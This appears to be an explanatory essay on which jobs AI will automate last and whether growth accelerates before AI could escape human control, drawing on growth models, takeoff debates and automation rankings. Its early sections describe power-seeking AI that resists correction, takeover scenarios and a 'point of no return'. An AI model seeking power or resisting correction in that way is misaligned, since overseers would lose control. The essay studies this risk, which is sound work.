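# Which occupations will be automated last, and what that means for when economic growth accelerates

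## Why does it matter which jobs are automated last?

Economists study the order in which jobs are automated mainly because it affects wages and employment. The order also matters to people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because it may determine whether AI speeds up world economic growth before or after AI systems become able to escape human control. If growth sped up first, the change would show up in ordinary economic statistics, which would warn governments and give them some time to respond. Governments would not get that warning if AI systems became able to escape control while world output was still growing at about 3% a year.

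In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued about this online with Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

### The 2020 exchange

Kokotajlo asked which technologies, other than artificial general intelligence (AGI), could make the world economy double in under eight years. AGI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do. He considered cheap energy, cheap resources from automated or undersea mines, robots and self-driving cars, 3D printing, and "narrow" AI built for particular purposes, but none seemed big enough. Energy and resources had become much cheaper in the United States over two centuries, yet the country's growth rate had hardly changed. He thought narrow AI was the most plausible candidate, but suspected that if it could invent new products, it could also invent AGI.

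Christiano thought that past accelerations had come from many improvements building on one another, and he expected the next one to come the same way. He compared it with the industrial revolution, when engines took over mechanical work from people and animals. That required many machines, each suited to its own kind of work, rather than a universal actuator able to make any movement. He argued that specialised software could similarly, and plausibly, take over almost all the tasks people now do without AGI. He expected much of the gain to come from cheap solar power, from automation in manufacturing, construction and services, and from higher productivity in the software industry itself.

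Christiano also thought that Kokotajlo underestimated how much growth had sped up in the past. British output per person grew by about 0.4% a year in 1800–1850, 1% in 1850–1900, 0.8% in 1900–1950 and 2.4% in 1950–2000. The last change tripled the growth rate, as a move from 3% to 9% would. This is a loose precedent because it covers only output per person in one country. Christiano also noted that the early twentieth century was a rough period for Britain and that some of the later growth may have been catching up. Kokotajlo accepted that growth rates had doubled more than once and could do so again.

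He first asked why growth had, if anything, slowed even though software had been taking over cognitive work for some seventy years. He allowed that there might be a good explanation, such as a long delay, as with Watt's steam engine, which dates from 1775. By his account, British growth stayed on trend for about a century afterwards. He then set out the following argument about jobs.

1. For many important tasks, the most competitive tool will be a fairly general system that behaves like an agent. Kokotajlo's comparison was the pickup truck, which does many jobs across many kinds of terrain, where a fixed machine does one job in one place.
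2. The classic problems of AI risk arise from systems of this type.
3. Such tasks make up much of certain jobs, and he named chief executives, generals and researchers. If these are "the last jobs to go", AI will already have taken over a great deal of other work when the dangerous systems appear, and the economy might be growing fast by then.
4. If AI takes over these jobs as early as the rest, or earlier, the danger arrives together with the technology that could speed up growth. Firms need time to adopt a technology before it raises output, so the danger comes slightly before the acceleration.

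Kokotajlo also argued that building AGI requires only a subset of the jobs in the economy. AI could take over that subset, and AGI could follow, while people were still doing most of the world's work. He thought the comparison with engines failed here. Specialised machines do little to help anyone build a humanoid robot, because the hard part is finding the right design. That is also the hard part of building AGI, but it is cognitive work, which narrow AI is taking over. If he was right, researchers matter more to the timing than the other two occupations, because automating AI research could speed up the automation of everything else.

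Another participant, Abram Demski, proposed fully automated manufacturing, in which factories build more factories without human labour, an idea he recalled from the economist Robin Hanson. Kokotajlo objected that machines had probably already replaced 90% or more of the industrial labour of fifty years earlier, yet growth had not doubled. The reply was that removing 90% of the workers makes each remaining worker about ten times as productive, whereas removing all of them leaves resources as the only limit. Kokotajlo doubted that manufacturing could eliminate human labour entirely before AGI, because parts of the process require making new plans and constantly adapting them.

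This side discussion reveals a weakness in the third step above. If production cannot expand without managers and designers, their work is a bottleneck task, meaning that output cannot keep growing without it, however much other work gets done. Automating these jobs last could then delay both the danger and the growth. Kokotajlo wrote only that the economy "might" be growing fast in that case, and growth models differ on how much a few remaining human tasks would slow growth.

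### What counts as automated

An occupation is a bundle of tasks. A chief executive, for example, reads reports, chooses between investments, appoints managers, reassures shareholders and answers to a board. AI may summarize the reports for years before any company lets it choose the investments. Talk of jobs "going" is therefore shorthand for AI taking over their tasks. Kokotajlo's condition was that the agent-like tasks be the last that AI takes over to a significant extent, which could be true even if every executive and general used AI all day.

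Work is automatable when AI could do it at acceptable quality and cost, and automated when AI actually does it. Forecasts often cover only when work becomes automatable. A report on AI takeoff from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures the time from when AI "could readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate 100%. Work may become automatable long before it is automated. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines a "diffusion gap" between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the time when AI does even half of them. The post gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Those are one person's guesses, but even a gap of a few years would be longer than the word "slightly" suggests in Kokotajlo's fourth step.

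Output rises only when firms put AI to work on a large scale, but a system able to plan a takeover could be dangerous while running in just a handful of data centres. If company law or a cautious board kept a human chief executive in place long after AI could do the job, that would be poor evidence that AI still couldn't plan a takeover.

"Classic AI risk" is the danger that capable AI systems pursuing their own goals take power from people. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) focuses on systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand the world accurately enough to represent what they would gain by holding power over people. Power is useful for almost any objective, so such a system with the wrong objectives would have a reason to seek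 power and resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%, calling the estimate subjective and highly unstable.

The date of such a takeover matters less than what Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, calls the point of no return, when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals who cannot be persuaded of the risk will soon build and release their own. Conquest might take years more, but the outcome would already be fixed. He adds that people may lose this influence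 gradually over several years. Whether growth or danger comes first therefore depends on whether growth accelerates before the point of no return.

### Doubling times and Christiano's test

Economic acceleration here means world output doubling in under eight years, which requires average growth above about 9% a year (2^(1/8) − 1). World output has grown about 3% a year since 1900, according to Davidson (2021) in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, which uses "explosive growth" to mean ten times that rate.

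| Time to double | Average growth per year | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30 years | about 2–3.5% | World economy since 1900 |
| 8 years | about 9% | Economic acceleration |
| 4 years | about 19% | First half of Christiano's test |
| 2.6 years | 30% | Explosive growth |
| 1 year | 100% | Second half of Christiano's test |

The test in the table comes from an essay Christiano published in February 2018. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to a dominant one. People had long argued about whether it would be fast or slow without agreeing on what those words meant. Christiano proposed that a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

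Even a "slow" takeoff could mean an economy growing at 19% a year, which would be outside all modern experience. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought very powerful AI should exist, and change a great deal, some years before incredibly powerful AI does. The world would then have already noticed AI by the time policymakers faced the most dangerous systems. He warned that the whole process might still last only a few years, and he left about a one-third chance of a fast takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

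There is little historical precedent for a fast takeoff in this sense. A study for the research group AI Impacts, with Kokotajlo as corresponding author, found two apparent cases in estimates of world output going far back into prehistory. In each, output doubled when no earlier doubling had taken four times as long or less. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, before which output had never doubled in 4,000 years or less. The other, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, coincides with the beginnings of farming, and the records for it are sparse. The industrial revolution is not among the cases, so by this measure it was a slow takeoff.

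However, output is an imperfect measure of AI progress. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could develop gradually and still fail the test, because a small sector can grow very quickly for years before it noticeably affects total output. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and grows at a constant rate, while everything else grows at 3% a year. If AI's part triples every year, total output a little more than doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI's part grows tenfold every year, total output rises by only about a quarter in the four years before that doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as fast.

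In the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, one commenter argues that AI can raise total output before it is able to replace people outright, because people and AI working together should produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. The commenter accepts that there are plausible arguments for this effect being weak, because full automation has large advantages.

### Why chief executives, generals and researchers?

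Kokotajlo gave his three occupations as examples, followed by an "etc.", and did not define the group, but what they have in common is fairly clear. Chief executives and generals direct other people, and researchers create knowledge that other people use. All three work over long periods with slow feedback. It can take years to learn whether a merger was wise, and a decade to learn whether the idea behind a line of research was right. A war plan may get its only real test in the war. Such work is agentic, meaning that it involves pursuing a goal over a long time, with little supervision, and changing the plan as events require. Slow feedback is one reason such work might be hard to automate, since developers can most easily train AI on tasks that they can repeat many times and score quickly.

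The other link between them is power. Carlsmith lists scientific research and business, military and political strategy among the tasks that confer it, so an AI system that excelled at this work would meet the first of his three conditions. But his list also includes engineering and persuasion, which are part of far more people's jobs, and he requires superiority at only some set of these tasks. An AI that outdid the best people at research and persuasion might be dangerous while every general and chief executive was still human. So even if most of the work that confers power is automated late, growth may not come safely first, because one early exception could bring the danger forward.

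That leaves two separate questions. The first is whether AI will take over the work of executives, generals and researchers before, alongside or after most other work. The second is what each order would imply for when growth accelerates and when the point of no return arrives. Even if chief executives are among the last to be automated, growth might not accelerate before the point of no return, either because the economy cannot speed up until their work is automated or because the point of no return comes about in a way that doesn't involve their jobs.

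## How fast can an economy grow while people still do some of the work?

Economists study how much the last human tasks would hold back growth by using models in which output depends on many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. They ask how far an abundance of one task can make up for a shortage of another. In these models, the remaining human tasks limit output, but the limit can be far above today's level. How fast the economy approaches that limit depends largely on how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks.

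### Output as a bundle of tasks

In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira described automation as machines taking over tasks that people had done. In his model, each additional task they take over raises both long-run growth and the share of income that goes to capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), Aghion, Jones and Jones looked for a variant of his model that fits the historical record better. Machines have been taking over tasks since the industrial revolution, but the working-paper version observes that growth and capital's share of income were both fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

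Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, add new tasks to the model. As machines take over old tasks, firms create new ones that people do better, so people always have more work to do. Capital's share then stays constant only if labour-intensive tasks keep arriving, as an essay on the website BBVA OpenMind points out.

Aghion and colleagues can explain the stability without new tasks, using Baumol's cost disease, an effect the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces many times more. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere to attract people to the profession, so concerts grow more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts, a rising share of spending goes to work whose productivity improves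 slowly, which slows the growth of the whole economy. Growth is limited by whatever is, in Aghion and colleagues' words, "essential and yet hard to improve".

How much the slow work limits growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At s = 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like wheels and engines in a car, where extra wheels are useless without extra engines. When s is between 0 and 1, doing more of the plentiful tasks raises output, but only up to a limit. At s = 1 or above, doing ever more of a single task would be enough to raise output without limit.

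### A ceiling on output

Imagine an economy with ten equally important tasks, in which people do one unit of each and output is 1. The standard formula is

Y = [average of y^((s − 1)/s)]^(s/(s − 1))

where Y is total output and y is the output of each task. With s = 0.5 it becomes simple: total output is 1 divided by the average of 1/y. Average speed works the same way on a journey with ten legs of equal length. If a traveller could cover nine of the legs instantly, the journey would still take a tenth of the original time, so the average speed would be ten times higher. Likewise, if machines did nine of the tasks in unlimited amounts, output would rise to 10 and stop there.

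That calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they could all move to the tenth task, people would do ten times as much of it, and output would reach 100.

For any share b of tasks that machines do without limit, and any s below 1, output can rise at most by a factor of

- (1/(1 − b))^(s/(1 − s)) if displaced workers cannot move to the remaining tasks;
- (1/(1 − b))^(1/(1 − s)) if they can.

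Output can rise a long way towards the ceiling before machine work becomes unlimited. If machines did only ten times as much of the nine tasks, and no workers switched tasks, output would still rise to 5.3.

The formula also covers the tenfold gain from the 2020 exchange about factories, which is the ceiling at s = 0 when machines take over 90% of the tasks and all the displaced workers move to the remaining 10%. Automating those remaining tasks as well removes the ceiling.

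### What the ceiling means for the last jobs

Suppose that chief executives, generals, researchers and people in similar work earn 3% of all US wages. The figure is an illustration, not an estimate. If machines did everything else in unlimited amounts, output could rise at most by these factors:

| s | Nobody can move into the last jobs | Displaced workers can move into them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) | 33 |
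| 0.2 | 2.4 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 1,100 |

For output to double in eight years, automation has to multiply it by only about 1.6, because ordinary growth of 3% a year already raises it by 27% over that time. Even if nobody could move into the last jobs, the ceiling would be above 1.6 for any s above roughly 0.12. An occupation this small can therefore prevent an eight-year doubling only if its work is nearly irreplaceable. It could still end a boom early, since a ceiling of 4.5, for example, allows two doublings, or less than six years of growth at 30% a year.

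*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses s = 0.3 for the US economy, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of these studies gives 0.3, and two recent papers give 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. These figures are an upper limit on s, because they include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines, whereas s describes only how well one task makes up for another. Computers provide a further check. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income paid for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have used so much more of it that its share rose. All this evidence is about averages over the whole economy, which can hide large differences between kinds of work, so it doesn't show how hard it would be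 to replace a chief executive.

The example also uses wage shares as task weights, although pay reflects bargaining power and scarcity as well as a task's importance. A general's salary, for instance, is a poor measure of what a country would lose without an army.

Leaving out capital matters more. Labour earns about two-thirds of US output, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital. If AI could do an unlimited amount of the human work outside the last jobs, but the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same, the ceiling at s = 0.5 would fall from 33 to just under 3. Firms can build more machines, so capital mainly limits how fast output can rise.

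Other simplifications make the ceiling too low. Executives can shift their own hours to work AI can't do, without waiting for other people to move into their jobs. If AI took over half of the work in the last jobs, and the people in them spent all their time on the other half, the ceiling at s = 0.2 would rise from 2.4 to 5.7. The formula also assumes that the last jobs must expand in proportion to output, but a company that doubles its sales does not need a second chief executive, and every factory can use the same discovery at once. A shortage of researchers would slow the growth of knowledge more than it would limit what the economy can make with existing knowledge.

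Prices would push in the same direction. As other work became cheap, the last jobs would take a growing share of all income. In the extreme case, where s = 0.5 and nobody can move into those jobs, they would take nearly all income and their pay would rise about 1,100-fold. Long before that, every capable person would be trying to enter those jobs, and AI developers would have an enormous incentive to automate them.

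### How fast the human share shrinks

A ceiling limits how much output can grow, not how fast. Jones and Tonetti's model also leads to a simple expression for speed. Suppose that machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, and that capital's share of income is stable. Output per person then grows at about

x/(1 − s)

plus whatever improvement people make at the tasks they keep. When machines take over some tasks, the same workforce concentrates on fewer, so more labour goes into each. Because the remaining tasks are the scarce ones, output rises by more than the labour per task does.

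Jones and Tonetti measure x at about 1.7% a year for US private business, which gives growth of roughly 2.4% when s = 0.3. They put human improvement at 0.5% a year. With these numbers, growth of 9% would require machines to take over about 6% of the remaining human tasks every year, which would halve the human tasks in about twelve years. Growth of 30% would require machines to take over about a fifth every year, halving the human tasks in a little over three years. People could still be doing a good deal of work when growth accelerated, provided their share of tasks was falling several times faster than it has so far.

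The expression assumes that displaced workers take up the remaining tasks. That is realistic when those tasks range from nursing to plumbing, but much less realistic when the tasks are to run companies, command armies and do research.

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future under two assumptions about machines. In both, research produces ideas that improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They call scarce tasks "weak links".

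In the first simulation, machines everywhere improve at the pace seen in private business since 1950, which is 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve. Annual growth per person rises slowly, from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. For 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always do 3% of them, so growth this century would not indicate whether a later acceleration is coming.

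In their other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they do in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks must always stay with people. The model has broken down by then, so infinite incomes are not a forecast, but the growth before that point is informative. It passes 9% about two decades before the last human tasks disappear. If 3% of tasks always stayed with people, growth would eventually fall back to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

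These dates are uncertain. The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about double the actual rate, so its dates are off from the first year. Jones and Tonetti label the March 2026 version preliminary, and by May Jones (2026) had raised the corresponding figure for 2040 from just under 10% to 13% in the slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones and Tonetti also had no existing record of which tasks machines had taken over, so they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines did in past decades. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, they can establish only that the advantage of machines over people in private business is at least 0.1 points a year, rather than at least 3.6.

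*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) considers even the fast simulation too slow and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones does. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

Some strikingly small estimates of the gains from automation hold the set of automated tasks fixed. Software is about 2% of the US economy, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would add about 2% to output at s = 0.5 and less at s = 0.3. They also consider the case where AI does unlimited amounts of all the work now done by cognitive labour, which they take to be half of all labour and so a third of the economy. At s = 0.3, output then rises by less than a fifth, assuming the displaced workers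 stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human work and did it equally well, the same formula would give a rise of nearly half. At s = 0.75, output would more than triple even if they stayed idle.

### When people stop being scarce

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens near the end of automation. They break work down into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to do the task. Walking over rough ground feels effortless to people, but it takes far more computation than adding up a column of figures. In their model, machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially over time.

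The outcome depends on how tasks are distributed by complexity. If complexity has an upper bound, as it might because the human brain has finite computing capacity, machines will be able to do every task within a finite time. If it has no bound, some tasks always remain for people. Wages can then rise forever if there are enough very complex tasks, but otherwise they eventually collapse, even though machines never do everything.

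Korinek and Suh simulate both possibilities. In a business-as-usual scenario with no bound, output and wages rise at about the same pace as in rich countries over the past century. In two other scenarios, machines can do every task, within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Growth is then about ten times as fast as under business as usual, most clearly in the five-year case, and wages collapse as full automation approaches.

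Their most useful result for the last jobs is that labour stops being scarce before full automation, once machines can do a large enough share of tasks. In the simplest version of the model, a unit of capital and a unit of labour do equal amounts of work. If the economy has four units of capital for every unit of labour, people supply a fifth of all the work it can do. Once machines can do more than four-fifths of the tasks, there are more people than the remaining tasks need. The others work alongside machines and earn what a machine would earn. The tasks that only people can do are still essential, but they are no longer a bottleneck, so output grows in proportion to capital plus labour.

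This state need not last. As firms build more machines, the threshold rises, and people become scarce again unless machines can also do more tasks. In Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario, for example, AI quickly takes over a large block of work, perhaps office work, and leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover as capital accumulates.

The threshold depends on everyone being able to do every human task. Korinek and Suh relax this assumption in an extension where people differ in skill, and find that a shrinking minority of "superstar" workers may earn ever-growing wages while most people's labour loses its value. Executives and researchers could end up in that minority, and former clerks would then be unable to relieve a shortage of people able to run companies. Korinek and Suh also find that a fixed supply of an input such as minerals can stop growth, however much work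 machines do.

### Which work does growth need?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must keep expanding, or become ever more valuable, for output to grow without limit. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows. He suggests that hospitality, literature, customer support and judging court cases may be supplementary, and he lists energy, logistics, decision-making, national security and the advance of science as likely bottlenecks. This puts all three of Kokotajlo's occupations among the likely bottlenecks.

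Restrepo assumes that AGI can do any work with a finite amount of computing power (compute), and that compute grows without limit. He takes AGI to include control of machinery, so this covers physical work too. From these assumptions he proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If people kept doing some bottleneck work while everything else expanded, that work would become more and more valuable until its value exceeded the fixed cost of the compute needed to do it. Automating it would then be worthwhile. Supplementary work is not certain to become that valuable, so people may keep some of it.

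Once AI does all the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does the scientific work, output grows faster than compute, because new knowledge makes each unit of compute more productive. Restrepo concludes that the growth rate of output need not keep rising without limit unless the growth rate of compute does. A steady rate could still be very high. By the estimates he cites, the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. If compute kept growing at that pace after AI had taken over all the bottleneck work, output would double about every 2.7 years, which is almost fast enough to count as explosive growth.

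His proof gives no dates and does not determine the order in which AI takes over the bottlenecks. If compute is scarce, the tasks done by workers with a given skill are automated in order of how much compute each one needs. If the constraint is knowing how to build the AI, each task is automated as soon as somebody discovers how. Strategic decisions might need little compute and still be automated late, because nobody had found a way to train a system to make them well.

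Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in a *Discussion* of Restrepo's chapter, argue that steady growth may require less automation than Restrepo says. If tasks can replace one another well enough, automating only some of them would let output grow forever, even if people kept doing the rest. They also point out that in some work, such as professional sport, customers are partly paying for a person to do it.

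Their other points favour slower growth. Materials such as rare earths may run short even if labour is plentiful. People also spend more on health care, education and entertainment as they grow richer, so when an economy can make ten times as much of everything, people will not want ten times as much of each product. Compute may not keep growing as fast as it has, either. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018, according to figures that Thompson and colleagues reproduce. The kinds of chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits, and once efficiency gains run out, doubling the amount of compute will double its cost.

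Cost also keeps some work from being automated after computers can do it. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of visual tasks that computers can already do, such as inspecting products. It concluded that employing people would remain cheaper for decades in much of this work, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If this holds more widely, people will keep doing many ordinary jobs long after AI can do them, because employing people will cost less. That would delay growth without delaying the danger from AI this capable.

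### The case for explosive growth

The strongest argument for growth above 30% a year starts from the fact that an economy can turn its savings into more chips and robots but not into more workers, at least not quickly. If chips and robots do everything workers do, the economy can build more of every input that limits output.

Davidson's 2021 report connects this to long-run history. For most of that history, a larger population produced more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output supported a still larger population, so growth sped up. This loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it because society can invest extra output directly in more AI workers, some of which would do research.

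*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) distinguishes three sources of acceleration. First, AI workers that the economy can multiply would bring back the loop in which more output supports more workers, who then produce more output. Second, the AI workforce could grow far faster than any human one. Third, if machines took over a large share of tasks within a few years, output would jump towards its new ceiling. The third source can raise growth while people still do some of the work. The other two are weaker for as long as essential human tasks remain.

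Full automation alone would not produce explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, owns capital worth 2.5 years of output and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year. Capital then grows by 3% a year (20%/2.5 − 5%). If machines did all the work and output rose in line with capital, output would also grow by 3%. To reach 30% with the same rate of investment, each unit of capital would have to produce more than four times as much. Advocates of explosive growth think this plausible, since a factory or data centre that needed no human staff could run day and night and expand as fast as similar facilities could make its parts.

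Research could supply that rise, and it makes growth explosive in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation. Their weak links delay the explosion but don't prevent it. In a simplified calculation, income becomes infinite 23 years after the start, but in the full simulation this takes about 40 years because machines must first take over almost all the scarce tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections to the idea that AI will cause explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks in production, difficulty aligning AI systems, and the possibility that firms may automate slowly. They judge most of these unlikely to be decisive on their own. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible once AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence in it is not yet justified.

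Opponents often point out that US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, adds that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth did not speed up. This is good evidence that machines that are very good at some tasks do not transform growth by themselves. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if machines did nearly all tasks, since no past technology came close to that. In the task-based model, the same low s produces both steady growth in the past and an explosion at the end.

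*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates long-run growth from investment in AI rather than from a list of tasks. It finds an expected rate of about 7% a year, with substantial risk around that figure. Its scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative growth by 2030. An average of 7% falls short of economic acceleration, but it could easily combine a large chance of ordinary growth with a small chance of much faster growth. The estimate also depends on investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

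AI could do great damage even while bottlenecks hold back growth. Jones's working paper, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), makes this point about deliberate misuse. Faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, but an attacker has to break only one. Someone with an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory while people still did most of the economy's work.

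## Which jobs were expected to go last, and which have resisted so far?

Growth models show why the last jobs to be automated matter, but they don't identify those jobs. Researchers have mostly asked experts which occupations look hard to automate. Before language models, the experts expected scientists and senior managers to be automated late, and drivers, clerks and shop workers early. Newer rankings reverse part of that order, and few occupations have disappeared so far.

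### A ranking of 702 occupations

The best-known ranking comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They began with 70 occupations whose prospects they felt sure about. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each one's tasks in O*NET, a US Labor Department database, and judged whether the best computer-controlled equipment of the time could do them, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought all its tasks could be automated, and a 0 otherwise.

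They argued that three kinds of work would be hard for computers: handling objects in cluttered or cramped places, creative work, and work that depends on understanding other people. They chose nine O*NET variables that measure how much of this work an occupation involves, including manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They then fitted a statistical model to how the nine variables related to the 0s and 1s, and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations was automatable.

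Frey and Osborne put the probability of becoming automatable above 70% for occupations that employed 47% of US workers. They meant that this could happen "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs would actually go, though people often quote the 47% as a forecast of job losses.

Chief executives scored 1.5%, which made them the 70th safest occupation. Much of their work is conferring with boards and staff and negotiating agreements, which the model treated as hard to automate. Medical scientists scored 0.5%, computer scientists 1.5% and physicists 10%. The ranking leaves out the armed forces, so it has no score for generals.

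The score for chief executives is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were among the 70 occupations that the researchers labelled by hand, and the researchers gave them a 0, meaning not automatable. The model could overrule a label, as it did when it gave surveyors 38% and judicial law clerks 41%, although the researchers had labelled both as automatable. The American Action Forum criticises these mismatches in *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, but Frey and Osborne intended the model to correct labels that did not fit the general pattern. The 1.5% score therefore means that the label for chief executives was consistent with the labels for similar jobs.

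Frey and Osborne also trained the model on half of the 70 occupations and tested it on the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, it ranked the first as more automatable about nine times in ten. Because the labels were the researchers' opinions, this confirms that those opinions were consistent, but not that they were right.

In a 2021 paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Georgieff and Milanez compared a similar set of risk scores with changes in employment in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew in both groups, by about 18% in low-risk occupations and about 6% in high-risk ones, so the scores had some predictive value. The comparison ends before language models came into wide use.

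### What AI researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some of them estimated when four occupations would become fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. They were told to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines, and any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with serving on a jury.

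The respondents expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to become automatable first, then surgeons, and AI researchers last. The gap between first and last has narrowed since a similar survey in 2016, because the dates for drivers, salespeople and surgeons moved later while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. Most of the recent change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Some respondents named the year when they saw an even chance of automation. After Grace and colleagues trimmed extreme answers, their average answer fell by about 22 years for AI researchers and six years for surgeons, and it hardly changed for truck drivers.

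Survey respondents also named existing occupations they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), the natural and social sciences (77), health care (56), management (49), and the arts, entertainment and media (39). This partly supports Kokotajlo's choice of researchers and chief executives. But people see more of the difficulties in their own work than in anyone else's, so respondents may have favored occupations close to their own.

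The dates for automating everything are much less reliable than this order. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their forecast gave a 50% chance only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two events should be close together, yet the forecasts are 69 years apart. The chart of dates also lists machines that can do every task ahead of machines that can do a surgeon's work.

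Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but the two questions differed in several ways. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 1,714 people got the question about tasks and 774 others got the one about occupations. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. Those asked about occupations had just considered four particular jobs and then tried to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. That may have led them to picture a hard case, whereas "every task" is easier to imagine as a single breakthrough.

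Even the format of the answer makes a large difference to the forecast. Half the respondents named the years by which machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave its chance of existing within 10, 20 and 40 years. The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and after 34 years in the second.

The averaging method may widen the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Grace and colleagues turn each person's answers into a curve of probability over time and average the curves, counting "never" as 100 million years. If a fifth of respondents answered "never", the others would have to reach an average of 62.5% before the combined forecast reached 50%. People may find it easier to say "never" about every occupation than about every task. The dates for a 10% chance fit this explanation, since they depend less on the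 doubters and are only ten years apart, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

### How language models changed the ranking

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) used human raters and the language model GPT-4 to assess, for each task in O*NET, whether access to a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without making the result worse. It called tasks that met this test "exposed". *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that over 46% of workers had jobs in which more than half of the tasks were exposed, counting software that developers were likely to build around the models.

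The newer estimates reversed part of the older ranking. Mathematicians and writers, whom Frey and Osborne had scored at about 5% and 4%, were now among the most exposed. Stonemasons and dishwashers, at 89% and 77% in the older list, had no exposed tasks. In general, better-paid occupations were more exposed, whereas Frey and Osborne had found them safer.

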